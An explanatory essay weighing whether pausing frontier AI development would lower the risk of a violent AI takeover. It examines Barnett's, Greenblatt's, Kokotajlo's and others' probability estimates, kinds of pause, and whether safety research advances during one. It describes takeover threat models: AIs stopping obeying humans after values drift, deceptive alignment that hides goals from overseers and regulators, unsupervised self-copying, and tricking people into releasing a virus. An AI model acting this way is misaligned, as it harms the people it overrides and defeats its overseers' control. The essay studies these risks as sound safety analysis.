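# Would Pausing AI Development Reduce the Risk of a Violent AI Takeover?

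## What is claimed about pauses and takeover by force?

Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that AI systems will one day take power from humans by force, and they want companies or governments to pause AI development to make this less likely. A pause is a halt, for a fixed or open-ended time, to raising the general capability of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In a slowdown, developers deliberately reduce the pace of capability growth without stopping it. The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Thousands of scientists and businesspeople signed it. That September a group of researchers and forecasters debated pausing, and the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought*, his summary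 of the debate, that they could not agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse.

Matthew Barnett, who took part in that debate, thinks a violent seizure of power by AIs is possible but unlikely, and that "pausing AI development would not meaningfully reduce the probability" of one. He wrote this in late 2025 in the discussion thread *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, where Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had criticized *The future of AI is already written*, an essay of 6 October 2025 by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil. Barnett added that even if a pause did lower the risk, the risk is small enough to accept in return for the billions of lives that faster AI development could save. This second argument weighs risks against benefits, and a reader can accept either argument without the other.

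He put no number on "unlikely" or "meaningfully", so people can misunderstand each other. Halving a 2% risk removes one percentage point, while halving a 40% risk removes twenty. Someone who starts from 2% can therefore call a pause nearly pointless and still agree with its supporters about the share of the risk it would remove. David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, came away convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little was about values. Those who opposed pausing were optimistic about alignment, the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.

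Barnett has a financial interest in the answer. He founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, and the company builds training environments for AI models and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. In these environments, a model does simulated office work, such as debugging an application, and learns from a grade on the result. The company's long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (April 2025) measured the market by the world's total wages, about $60 trillion a year. A halt to frontier training would presumably hurt the business. Kulveit suspected that the founders' careers had shaped their opinions, and a commenter answered that they had held similar opinions well before the company existed. The commenter was right about pauses, at least, since Barnett had already argued against most forms of pause in September 2023, when he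 worked at the research group Epoch AI.

### Violent and peaceful disempowerment

The claim covers only what Barnett calls violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power from humans by force or other unlawful means, against the wishes of human society. He distinguishes this from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans hand power to AIs through legal and economic processes. In 2023 he complained that the phrase "AI takeover" suggests a violent revolution but can also describe a world in which humans grant AIs legal rights and then hire them, by fair means, to govern. He would welcome such a world, and supports legal rights for AIs partly for that reason. He condemns violence, and in a later post, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, he predicted peaceful coexistence and wrote that it would be a terrible tragedy if AIs turned on humans.

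One commenter in Kulveit's thread asked about a case that falls between the two, in which AIs break no law but buy up farmland for other uses over some months or years, leaving large numbers of people unable to feed themselves. Barnett agreed that this would be bad, whether humans or AIs caused it, but he did not expect it. He argued that automation would create such abundance that people could live on dividends, interest, asset sales, welfare programmes, charity, help from relatives, or jobs in which customers prefer a human, such as childcare. The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that the number of such jobs would be negligible compared with the number of people who now depend on work, and that people whose labour nobody needs would have lost the bargaining power that gets them a share of the abundance.

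The objection counts against Barnett's moral view, since a lawful transfer of power can end about as badly as a conquest. It counts less against his claim about pauses, because destitution through lawful trade is not a seizure of power and would need a different remedy. Many published estimates do not separate the two. They concern misaligned AI takeover, in which an AI gains a large share of power without its developers intending it. That includes violent disempowerment, but also an AI coming to run much of an economy through lawful dealings that its developers never meant to allow. A figure for misaligned takeover will therefore usually be too high as an estimate of the chance of a takeover by force.

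Barnett has described how one kind of disempowerment could turn into the other. In his 2023 scenario, AIs and robots go from producing a tenth of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. Humans retire and hand over power, keeping only their titles. The AIs are content to serve at first, but their values drift, and eventually they decide to stop listening to humans and follow other rules. Humans are then disempowered or go extinct. The scenario requires no deception, and the AIs are almost perfectly aligned at the start. In his reply to Kulveit, Barnett wrote that this was still his best guess at how AI could go wrong, though he regretted using the word "disempowerment" so loosely.

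The handover in this story is lawful, but its last step may not be. If AIs were still formally required to obey humans and stopped doing so, they would be taking power that nobody had offered them. If people resisted and the AIs overrode them, the disempowerment would be violent even though it began peacefully. A low probability of sudden revolt therefore does not by itself make force unlikely later, when humans have already given up most of their means of resisting it.

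### What a takeover by force requires

AIs can take power by force only if four conditions hold at once: they have a motive, they have the capability to win, they have an opportunity to act, and the human defence fails. The probability of a takeover is the probability that some AIs have the motive, multiplied by the probability of each later condition given that the earlier ones hold. If each of these probabilities were 50%, the probability of a takeover would be about 6%. The conditions are hardly independent, though. A sufficiently capable AI may create its own opportunities, and a human defence that would stop a weak system may be useless against a strong one.

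Barnett's optimism rests mostly on his view that AIs would have little motive to take over. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he compared AIs with genetically engineered humans, who he expected would largely work within existing institutions and have little reason to overthrow them. He also took the apparently ethical conduct of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as a sign that alignment carries over to new situations much as good character does in people. He allowed that GPT-4 might have been faking, though he found this less plausible than the simple explanation, and that success with GPT-4 does not show that AIs smarter than humans will be easy to align. This second concession is important because GPT-4 could not have seized power whatever it wanted. Several participants in the 2023 debate worried about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well towards people who have power over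 it while pursuing different goals. Extra time would make a motive for takeover less likely if researchers used it to learn how to detect such goals or avoid creating them.

A pause directly limits AI capability, but only while it lasts. No one knows how capable an AI would have to be to take over. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would presumably be enough, and weaker AI might be too. How much a pause reduces the risk therefore depends heavily on how quickly capability grows after it ends. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff, which is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. People most often expect a fast takeoff to begin with AI R&D automation, when AIs can do the work of AI researchers without human help. If AIs then improve AI very quickly, the result is called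 an intelligence explosion, and humans would have little time to correct mistakes.

An AI's opportunity to take over by force depends on its access to networks, money, laboratories, weapons, and computers on which it could run copies of itself without supervision. Developers can restrict access to all of these, and a pause would give them time to secure their data centres and build better monitoring. Some researchers doubt that this would be enough for very powerful systems, which might endanger people from inside an isolated test environment before any regulator had approved them. Humans can also choose to give AIs more access, as in a handoff, when they entrust safety and alignment work to AIs they can no longer fully check. From then on, an AI with bad motives would be working on the safeguards meant to restrain it.

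The last condition, a failure of human defence, receives less attention in arguments about pausing than it should. A commenter in Kulveit's thread argued that ordinary people have lived relatively well in modern times because firearms made mass armies worthwhile, so rulers needed many people who could shoot. AI weapons would end that need. Kulveit replied that one form of power can be converted into another, and that modern militaries, though small, could already put down much larger popular unrest if they had the will, but economic power and culture hold them back. Both accounts are about rulers and their subjects, but they are also relevant to AIs, because an AI that controlled automated forces would not need human soldiers, who can refuse orders. A pause might give governments time to protect weapons and infrastructure against such an AI. But armies might also keep automating during the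 pause, since a halt to frontier training would not stop them from using existing models.

A pause could give people time to reduce an AI's motive and opportunity for a violent takeover and to strengthen defences against one, if they use it for that work. Barnett doubts that a halt would help safety research much.

### Kinds of pause

Policies called "pauses" differ widely in when they begin, what they forbid, who takes part and how long they last.

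The 2023 letter asked for an immediate six-month halt, and the organisers of the debate that autumn could not find one participant willing to defend it. According to *Pause For Thought*, most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Once the halt ended, the world would be roughly where it had been, except that chips would be faster and cheaper. A compute overhang is computing power that accumulates like this while AI software is held back, and that allows a sudden jump once the restriction ends. Companies and countries that ignored the halt would also have caught up with those that observed it.

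Other participants wanted to wait and pause just before dangerous AI arrives, which today would mean close to the automation of AI R&D. Alignment researchers would then have more advanced models to study. The length of the pause would depend on the lead of those who pause. If Western companies were about to build a dangerous system and China were two years behind, the West could stop for just under two years and still be first. One leading laboratory could in theory do this alone, using its own lead to work on safety, though an agreement among laboratories or governments would allow a longer pause. The plan's weakness is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is about to arrive or how large the lead is.

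Manheim's version has no set end date. Development of frontier models would wait until governments had set up a regulator that could test them for signs of danger, much as the US Food and Drug Administration tests medicines. This would fail if AIs could deceive the regulator. People who expect such deception tend to favour a total stop, lasting decades if possible. Every major power would eventually have to join, because non-participants could otherwise keep developing AI on their own chips, and better training methods would keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model requires. Alexander tried a forecasting tool that then predicted transformative AI for 2040. Under its most drastic limits on everyone's computing power, the predicted date moved to 2070 at the latest.

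The scope of a pause matters as much as its length. A ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power leaves developers free to build smaller models, find new uses for old ones and invent more efficient algorithms. A limit on the supply of AI chips would restrict more of this work. Barnett, in the comments under *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, described a chip limit as the most prominent proposal and pointed out that it would slow robotics too, because training robots also takes a lot of computation. Restrictions on algorithms would close the remaining gap, but they would have to govern what researchers may discover and publish, which is far harder to police than the supply of chips.

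Barnett does not specify in his sentence in Kulveit's thread which of these he meant. His claim is easy to defend for a six-month halt by a few American companies, and many supporters of pausing would agree with him. It is much harder to defend for a ten-year halt that starts shortly before AI R&D is automated and binds both the United States and China.

### Postponing a takeover and making it less likely

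Suppose that AIs able to seize power would arrive in three years, and that there is a 10% chance they would promptly do so. A five-year halt that starts now and holds would cut the chance of a takeover within the next five years from 10% to almost nothing. This reduction follows from the delay alone, so it isn't evidence that the halt made anyone safer in the long run. After development resumes, the same systems would arrive five years late, and if nothing else has changed, there would still be a 10% chance that they would promptly seize power.

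Whether the wait achieved more than a delay depends on two quantities. Risk at launch is the probability of catastrophe when a very capable AI is finally deployed. The rate of safety progress is the fraction of that risk that safety work removes each year. If safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk in each of the five extra years, the 10% risk would fall to about 5.9%. If the rate were zero, the risk would stay at 10%. A compute overhang, or a race among countries that never stopped, could push it above 10%.

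Barnett and colleagues argue in an October 2025 essay that a pause would only delay AI development. They say physical constraints and economic incentives lead humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it decides. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. They argue that human cloning is not a counterexample because it would take decades or longer to bring a competitive advantage, whereas AI would bring one quickly.

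The argument is stronger on whether AI will arrive than on what it will be like when it does. A commenter in Kulveit's thread compared stopping a car at 60 miles an hour with the brakes to stopping it against a wall. The car stops either way, but the passengers strongly prefer the brakes. Another wrote that delay is meant to change crucial details of the outcome, so the relevant comparison is between building superintelligence earlier, knowing less about how to do it properly, and building it later. The essay's own example of nuclear weapons somewhat supports these commenters, because much about the consequences of the weapons was still open after they were invented. Many countries did build them, as Barnett and his co-authors say, but stockpiles have since shrunk from their Cold War peak and no government has used one in war since 1945.

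Kulveit went further and suggested that humanity might learn to act as a coordinated whole and choose its technologies deliberately. A critic in the thread replied that such a change, if it came at all, would take a hundred years or more, while the problem with AI would arrive in ten to fifty. The critic is probably right about the timescale, but a pause would be worthwhile even without that change if safety work progressed fast enough to outweigh any dangers the pause itself created. Barnett is in effect betting that it would not, or that the risk at launch is too small for the extra progress to matter.

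## How likely is a takeover, with and without a slowdown?

How much a pause could achieve depends on how likely a takeover is without one. AIs have never seized a country, so every published probability of a takeover is somebody's judgement. People also estimate the chances of different events, such as everyone dying, humans losing control of AI, or a tenth of the world's population dying within five years. Two people who give very different figures may therefore agree about most things.

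### The default risk

In an online exchange in 2025, Barnett compared estimates with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at about 30% if someone builds transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought there was an 85% chance that someone would build it and guessed, with very low confidence, that one takeover in four would end in human extinction. Multiplying the three numbers (0.85 × 0.30 × 0.25) gives about 6%, his estimate of the chance that AI directly causes human extinction in the next 30 years. Barnett's estimate was 4%.

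Barnett and Greenblatt barely differ on extinction, but they may differ more on takeover, because Barnett's 4% excludes takeovers that humanity survives. If he shared Greenblatt's guess that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, his 4% would imply a takeover risk of about 16%. If he expected any AI that seized power to kill everyone, the takeover risk would be close to 4%. His 4% is therefore not directly comparable to Greenblatt's 30%, which includes takeovers that humanity survives.

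Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, are far more pessimistic. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, amounts to a claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Soares put it more mildly in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, calling everyone's death "the most likely outcome". Neither statement includes a numerical probability. Because the title's claim applies only if someone builds superintelligence, a permanent halt would, on this view, remove nearly all of the risk, but a pause would remove almost none if companies then went back to the same methods.

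Several people inside the leading laboratories have given figures in between. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called the number absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Nanda and Irving spoke in interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which the Czech technology site SMARTmania described in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that its sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

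The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the choice of event matters. In 2023 he gave AI takeover a 22% chance, but he gave 46% to the broader possibility that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He sounds more worried than before, but it is hard to say by how much without a number.

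The research group AI Impacts surveyed about 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Of these, 1,489 answered a question about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, twice the 2023 figure according to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online guide to AI scenarios. The mean was 18% because a minority gave very high numbers. The writer Hanania noted in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a post sponsored by Mechanize, that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more.

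The 10% figure may be unreliable. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The answers are also almost two years old and predate AI developments in 2026. The wording of such questions is disputed too. After the 2023 survey, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts had framed its questions about extinction. AI Impacts had asked about extinction in four ways that year. The median answer was 5% or more each time, but the share of participants who answered 10% or more ranged from a third to a half.

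A team at University College London got a different impression when it asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them. Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of them seemed preoccupied with extinction. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still spend more time worrying about misinformation or surveillance, which are already here.

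Skilled forecasters have usually given much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave it 3%. Globaia converted these into yearly risks of about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,500, and compared them with the 1 in 10,000 that society tolerates for the failure of a single existing dam. The researchers' 10% has no yearly equivalent because their question had no end date. This may explain part of the gap between the researchers and the forecasters, and another part may exist because the researchers also counted futures in which people survive but are powerless.

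All these default figures may already include some chance of a pause. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that optimistic forecasters may be expecting governments to ban or restrict the technology, in which case their optimism isn't a reason against restrictions. The effect can be large. Suppose a forecaster puts takeover at 30% overall, gives a strong slowdown a 50% chance, and believes the risk would be 7% with one. The risk without a slowdown must then be 53%, because the average of 7% and 53% is 30%. If the forecaster gave the slowdown only a 10% chance, the risk without it would be about 33%. Forecasters do expect some government action. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety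 grounds by 2030.

### Estimates for faster and slower progress

In the same survey, which ran in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also came fairly close to asking what a slowdown would achieve. It asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans in both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% with rapid progress.

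The two risk figures for 2100 differ by a factor of five, which suggests that slower progress would do more than postpone the risk. If the lower risk by 2030 were only a delay, the risk in the slow scenario would have seventy years to catch up, and the 2100 figures should be fairly close. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt.

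Some of the five-fold difference in risk probably reflects what forecasters would infer about the technology from slow progress, so it doesn't show that a pause would divide the risk by five. The forecasters were told how fast AI progresses but not why. If progress is slow up to 2030, the most likely reason may be that powerful AI is harder to build than people thought, and then it might remain weak for decades. A pause would deliberately halt progress that could have been rapid, and the technical knowledge and much of the hardware would be ready when it ended. A panel could test this explanation of the difference by adding a third scenario, in which progress is slow only because governments have stopped it.

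More than half of the AI researchers in a poll described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) favour slowing or stopping frontier development. We can't infer from this how much they think it would lower the risk of a takeover, because they may expect a large reduction or think that even a slight one would justify it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said in a July 2026 interview that loss of control is more likely than not if companies and countries keep racing (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). His project's scenario *AI 2040* depicts a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. With the deal in force, he still saw roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The project's *AI 2040* announcement presents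 the deal as a recommendation, not a prediction, and the team gives it or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening.

That is a large improvement by his own estimates, though the two events are not quite the same, since a total catastrophe could also come from a war or from a small group using AI to seize power. Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk after a ten-year slowdown is also several times Barnett's estimate of extinction risk without any slowdown.

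Greenblatt has published the widest range of conditional estimates. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, from most to least political will. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives the world ten years for extensive safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months, which it uses for alignment work before a quick and possibly makeshift handoff to AIs. Under Plan D, the company has little interest in the problem, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, and the best that worried people can do is try to create political will.

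An AI-generated abstract of the post puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. It gives no risk figures for Plans B, C or D, and no lead times for Plans D or E.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Misaligned takeover | Not stated | Transformative AI arrives | About 30% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Extinction caused directly by AI | 30 years | None | About 6% |
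| Barnett, 2025 | Extinction caused directly by AI | 30 years | None | 4% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | Not stated | None | 22% |
| Soares, in Scripps News | Everyone dies | Not stated | None stated | "Most likely", no number |
| Hubinger, in the L.A. Times | Extinction from AI | 10 years | None | Over 10% |
| Nanda, in SMARTmania | Extinction | Not stated | None | At least 10% |
| Irving, in SMARTmania | Extinction | Not stated | None | About 50% |
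| AI researchers, December 2024, in SMARTmania | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No end date | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Superforecasters, 2022, in Globaia | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022, in Globaia | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | None | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
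| Expert panel, 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours | Loss of control | Not stated | The race continues | Over 50% |
| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours | Total catastrophe | Not stated | The *AI 2040* deal | Roughly 15% |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Not stated | Plan A, ten years of lead time | 7% |
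| Greenblatt | AI takeover | Not stated | Plan E, almost no effort | 75% |

### Time and political will

A world that carries out Plan A differs from a Plan E world in nearly everything that matters for safety, so the drop from 75% to 7% can't be credited to the ten extra years alone. Under Plan A, governments cooperate, safety teams have plenty of money and computing power, and the people in charge take the problem seriously and are presumably more competent at dealing with it. If time alone were responsible, safety work would have to remove about 21% of the remaining risk every year for a decade. Ten more years of Plan E, with hardly anyone working on the problem, might leave the risk close to 75%.

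Suppose that the will, money and competence of Plan A would halve the risk, from 75% to 37.5%, even if development continued at full speed. Safety work over the ten years would then have to remove about 15% of the remaining risk each year to account for the rest of the reduction. If will, money and competence removed two thirds of the risk instead, 12% a year would be enough. Greenblatt's two figures are consistent with either split, and with many others.

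To separate the effect of time from that of political will, it would help to have estimates for two more scenarios. In one, everybody tries as hard as under Plan A but gains no time. In the other, development stops for ten years for an unrelated reason, such as a war that cuts off the chip supply, and nobody puts much effort into safety. The second scenario is relevant to actual proposals because if a government forced a halt on unwilling companies and funded no research in the meantime, the world would get much of the time Plan A provides but little of the political will.

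Knowing the risks under the middle plans would help a little. If most of the reduction came between Plans E and D, a small, determined team inside a company would achieve most of it without any pause. If most of it came between Plans C and A, where the lead grows from months to ten years, time would be a better explanation, although political will also grows between those plans. In the abstract, Greenblatt recommends focusing mainly on Plans C and D and stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. This advice is about what is achievable, so it is consistent with thinking that Plan A would be much safer.

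Political will might also be a sign of how dangerous the AIs are, since governments would be more willing to sign a deal if AIs had already done something frightening. If that happens mostly in worlds where alignment is unusually hard, then governments would be using Plan A in the worst cases, and a simple comparison of takeover risk with and without the plan would understate how much it helps. But AIs that reveal their bad motives early, while they are still weak, may be the easiest to correct, and then the comparison would overstate how much the plan helps.

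The plans in *AI 2040* are labelled with similar letters and have the same problem. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi, summarises the alternatives to the deal: fighting China, including by sabotaging rival projects to gain time (Plan B), spending the leading company's head start (Plan C), racing to superintelligence (Plan D) and shutting everything down (Plan S). Plan B would gain the United States time but make a war more likely. A year gained that way is presumably worth less than a year gained by agreement, when both sides can share what they learn about safety.

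Greenblatt, whom Zvi quotes on the *AI 2040* deal, seems to think that its benefits don't come from the delay alone. He expects the plan to hold up fairly well even if it is implemented partially or poorly, and says that its core of verification and very strong transparency would already "go pretty far". Transparency could lower the risk even without a pause, since outside researchers could spot dangers in a company's training methods that the company had missed or ignored.

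Soares also doubts that the extra years would do much by themselves, but his reason is more pessimistic. He expects humans and AIs who work together on alignment under the deal to converge on wrong answers, and thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods. He values the deal mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down. The ten years would then help by changing what governments want, so it would be impossible, even in principle, to separate the effects of time and political will.

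Greenblatt separately estimates that a well-timed two-year pause would cut takeover risk by a third to a half. This is better evidence about the effect of delay, because he compares the same world with and without the pause. But he assumes that developers would spend most of their effort during the pause on alignment.

### The missing figure for takeover by force

The table gives no probability for violent disempowerment alone. Greenblatt's 30% covers any misaligned takeover, including a lawful one. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed could include in their estimates a future in which humans slowly and legally lose all influence. David Krueger, who heads a non-profit that works on large-scale AI risks, described a similar process to the L.A. Times, in which people hand more and more power to AI as it automates more of the economy.

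The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated deaths from AI, which can occur without a takeover. When asked about a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, its forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted weapons. Humans could be giving the orders in many of these cases. Deaths are a practical measure for forecasters because it is much easier to establish afterwards how many people died than whether a transfer of power was lawful.

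Estimates of extinction risk are probably the closest substitute for estimates of violent takeover, because the extinction scenarios people describe mostly involve violence. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a superintelligent AI might trick a human into making and releasing a deadly virus, and Soares suggested that it might create its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such a project would most likely fail because every step in assembling a pathogen has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that the claims are unfalsifiable. Xing's doubts apply less to a takeover than to extinction, because an AI could take power without killing everyone and might not need a virus to do it.

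Greenblatt's estimates of an 85% chance of transformative AI and a 30% chance of takeover after that imply about a 26% chance of takeover of any kind. If AIs that drove humans extinct would nearly always do it by force, his probability of a violent takeover is roughly between 6% and 26%. Where it falls in that range depends on how many of the takeovers that humanity survives would be violent, which he did not estimate. Under the same assumption, Barnett's 4% gives only a lower bound.

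Researchers have surveyed experts to find out which catastrophes they have in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* described one such survey several years before the current models existed. A new version that listed takeover by force as a separate answer, and asked about it with and without a pause, would be more useful for judging Barnett's claim than another estimate of the total risk. A halt to frontier training might do a lot to prevent a sudden seizure of power by a much more capable AI, but little to stop companies and governments from handing more decisions to the models they already have. In that case, a pause would lower the risk of a violent takeover by a larger proportion than the risk of takeover in general.

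## Would safety research make progress during a pause?

Barnett doubts that a one-year pause would do much to lower his 4% estimate of extinction risk, partly because he doubts that researchers would achieve much in that year. He thinks a pause would interrupt the feedback loop that safety research needs, in which companies build a system, real-world use reveals some of its faults, and developers fix them in the next one.

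The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) had already made this argument at greater length in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She wrote that nobody gets a complex system exactly right on the first try, so developers must be able to evaluate an AI's behaviour, then choose and make corrections. Under a pause, researchers could experiment only with GPT-4 and weaker models, which she considered fairly well aligned already. She also thought that alignment and capability work were almost inseparable. Training on human feedback, for example, had made language models both better behaved and more useful.

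As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring another such period, in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment refutes them. Barnett likewise thinks the theoretical research associated with LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, has done almost nothing to make existing systems safe.

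The comparison with the years before 2020 is weak if the pause starts now, because researchers had no capable models to study then. They have plenty today and would keep them during a pause. Greenblatt told Barnett that almost everyone in the field is also pessimistic about theory. Among the 32 top-ranked AI posts on LessWrong from 2024, he counted about seven on empirical research and none on theoretical research. He also pointed out that if work done in advance is worth little, more of the useful work has to happen once powerful AIs exist, which makes extra time at that stage more valuable. He conceded that the failure of theory might also be a reason to expect less from safety research in general.

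### A late and partial halt

The pause Greenblatt defends would preserve much of the feedback. He would wait until AIs can automate all the work relevant to safety, and then halt only the growth of general capability. Companies could keep deploying AI and finding new uses for it, so the feedback from real-world use that Barnett describes would continue. They might also be allowed to make models cheaper or faster and to improve algorithms, as long as nobody trained an AI that substantially surpassed the fixed level. Researchers would lose the chance to build more capable models and find out how those misbehave, which is the feedback Belrose cares about most.

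Greenblatt wants this halt only if takeoff would otherwise be fast. He thinks AIs might go from matching human experts and automating AI R&D to being vastly superhuman in less than a year, and possibly in less than four months. Developers would then slow down just enough to stretch this period to at least 2.5 years. They would not slow down if the period already looked likely to last much longer than that, or if alignment were already so robust that they could confidently hand over to AIs immediately. Greenblatt doubts alignment will be that robust.

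His main argument is that a fast takeoff alone would destroy the feedback loop. Humans might have only a few months between getting AIs good enough for a safe handoff and having to make it. That is too short to entrust open-ended work to the AIs, see what goes wrong and correct it. Experience with earlier AIs might not carry over, because capabilities would be changing so fast. Once AIs take on tasks whose results humans cannot check, problems may also appear that never showed up in simpler work.

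Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from fast takeoffs, because people would have little time to evaluate an AI and intervene. She quotes Yudkowsky's claim that humanity must get things right "on the first sufficiently-critical try", and cites Soares's comparison of a safe AI to a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. But she expects a slow takeoff by default, partly because models gain less and less from additional computing power, and she fears that a pause would cause a fast one.

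Greenblatt assumed that Barnett also considers a fast takeoff unlikely. If Barnett is right about that, the conditions for Greenblatt's pause would probably never arise, so Barnett would give up little by agreeing to it in advance. He could still object that nobody will be able to tell in time how fast takeoff will be, or that whoever enforces the halt would gain too much power. Greenblatt admits that a well-timed conditional slowdown would be very hard to carry out.

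### Ten times the time and ten times the effort

Greenblatt expects that without a pause, humans would have perhaps a few months between the full automation of AI R&D and the handoff. Developers would put between 3% and 20% of their effort into safety-relevant alignment work, and he uses 7% for his calculation. With the pause, they would have two more years and might spend 70% of their effort on alignment. He counts this as ten times the time and ten times the share of effort, or a hundred times as much work.

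The arithmetic is right if "a few months" means about two and a half. Two and a half months at 7% equal 0.17 months of full effort, while two years at 70% equal 16.8 months. The factor is much smaller under less favourable assumptions. If humans had six months without a pause and developers already spent 20% of their effort on alignment, the pause would multiply the work by about 15.

Greenblatt expects such a pause to cut the risk of misaligned takeover "by around 1/2 or maybe 1/3". His default estimate is 30%, so halving it would leave 15%. The "1/3" is ambiguous. Read literally, it would leave 20%, but he may have meant that only a third of the risk would remain, which is 10%. On the literal reading, the rate of safety progress would be about 18% to 29% a year.

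This estimate requires only modest returns from the extra work. Suppose, for illustration, that multiplying total effort by *k* multiplies the risk by *k*^(−*a*). A hundredfold increase in effort would then halve the risk if the exponent *a* were only about 0.15. At that value, doubling the effort would remove about 10% of the risk, and ten times the effort would remove about 29%. The exponent would be 0.09 if the pause removed a third of the risk, and 0.24 if it removed two thirds. Greenblatt did not use this formula, but his figures are consistent with steeply diminishing returns to safety research. The effect of his pause would be negligible only if the returns were even lower or the extra work never happened.

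The extra alignment work may well not happen, since a pause doesn't by itself move anyone from capability research to alignment. If developers gained the two years but kept alignment at 7% of their effort, total alignment work would grow about elevenfold, and with an exponent of 0.15 the risk would fall by about 30% instead of 50%. That would keep more than half of the benefit, but only if the people still working on capabilities did nothing to increase the danger in the meantime.

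The hundredfold figure also leaves out everything researchers learn before the pause. If the earlier work that still applies to the new AIs were ten times what people would do in those last few months, the pause would multiply the total by only about ten. Halving the risk would then require an exponent of 0.3. Greenblatt expects a lot of earlier work, but he thinks it may not transfer well to AIs this capable and may be too little because researchers did it without much help from AIs.

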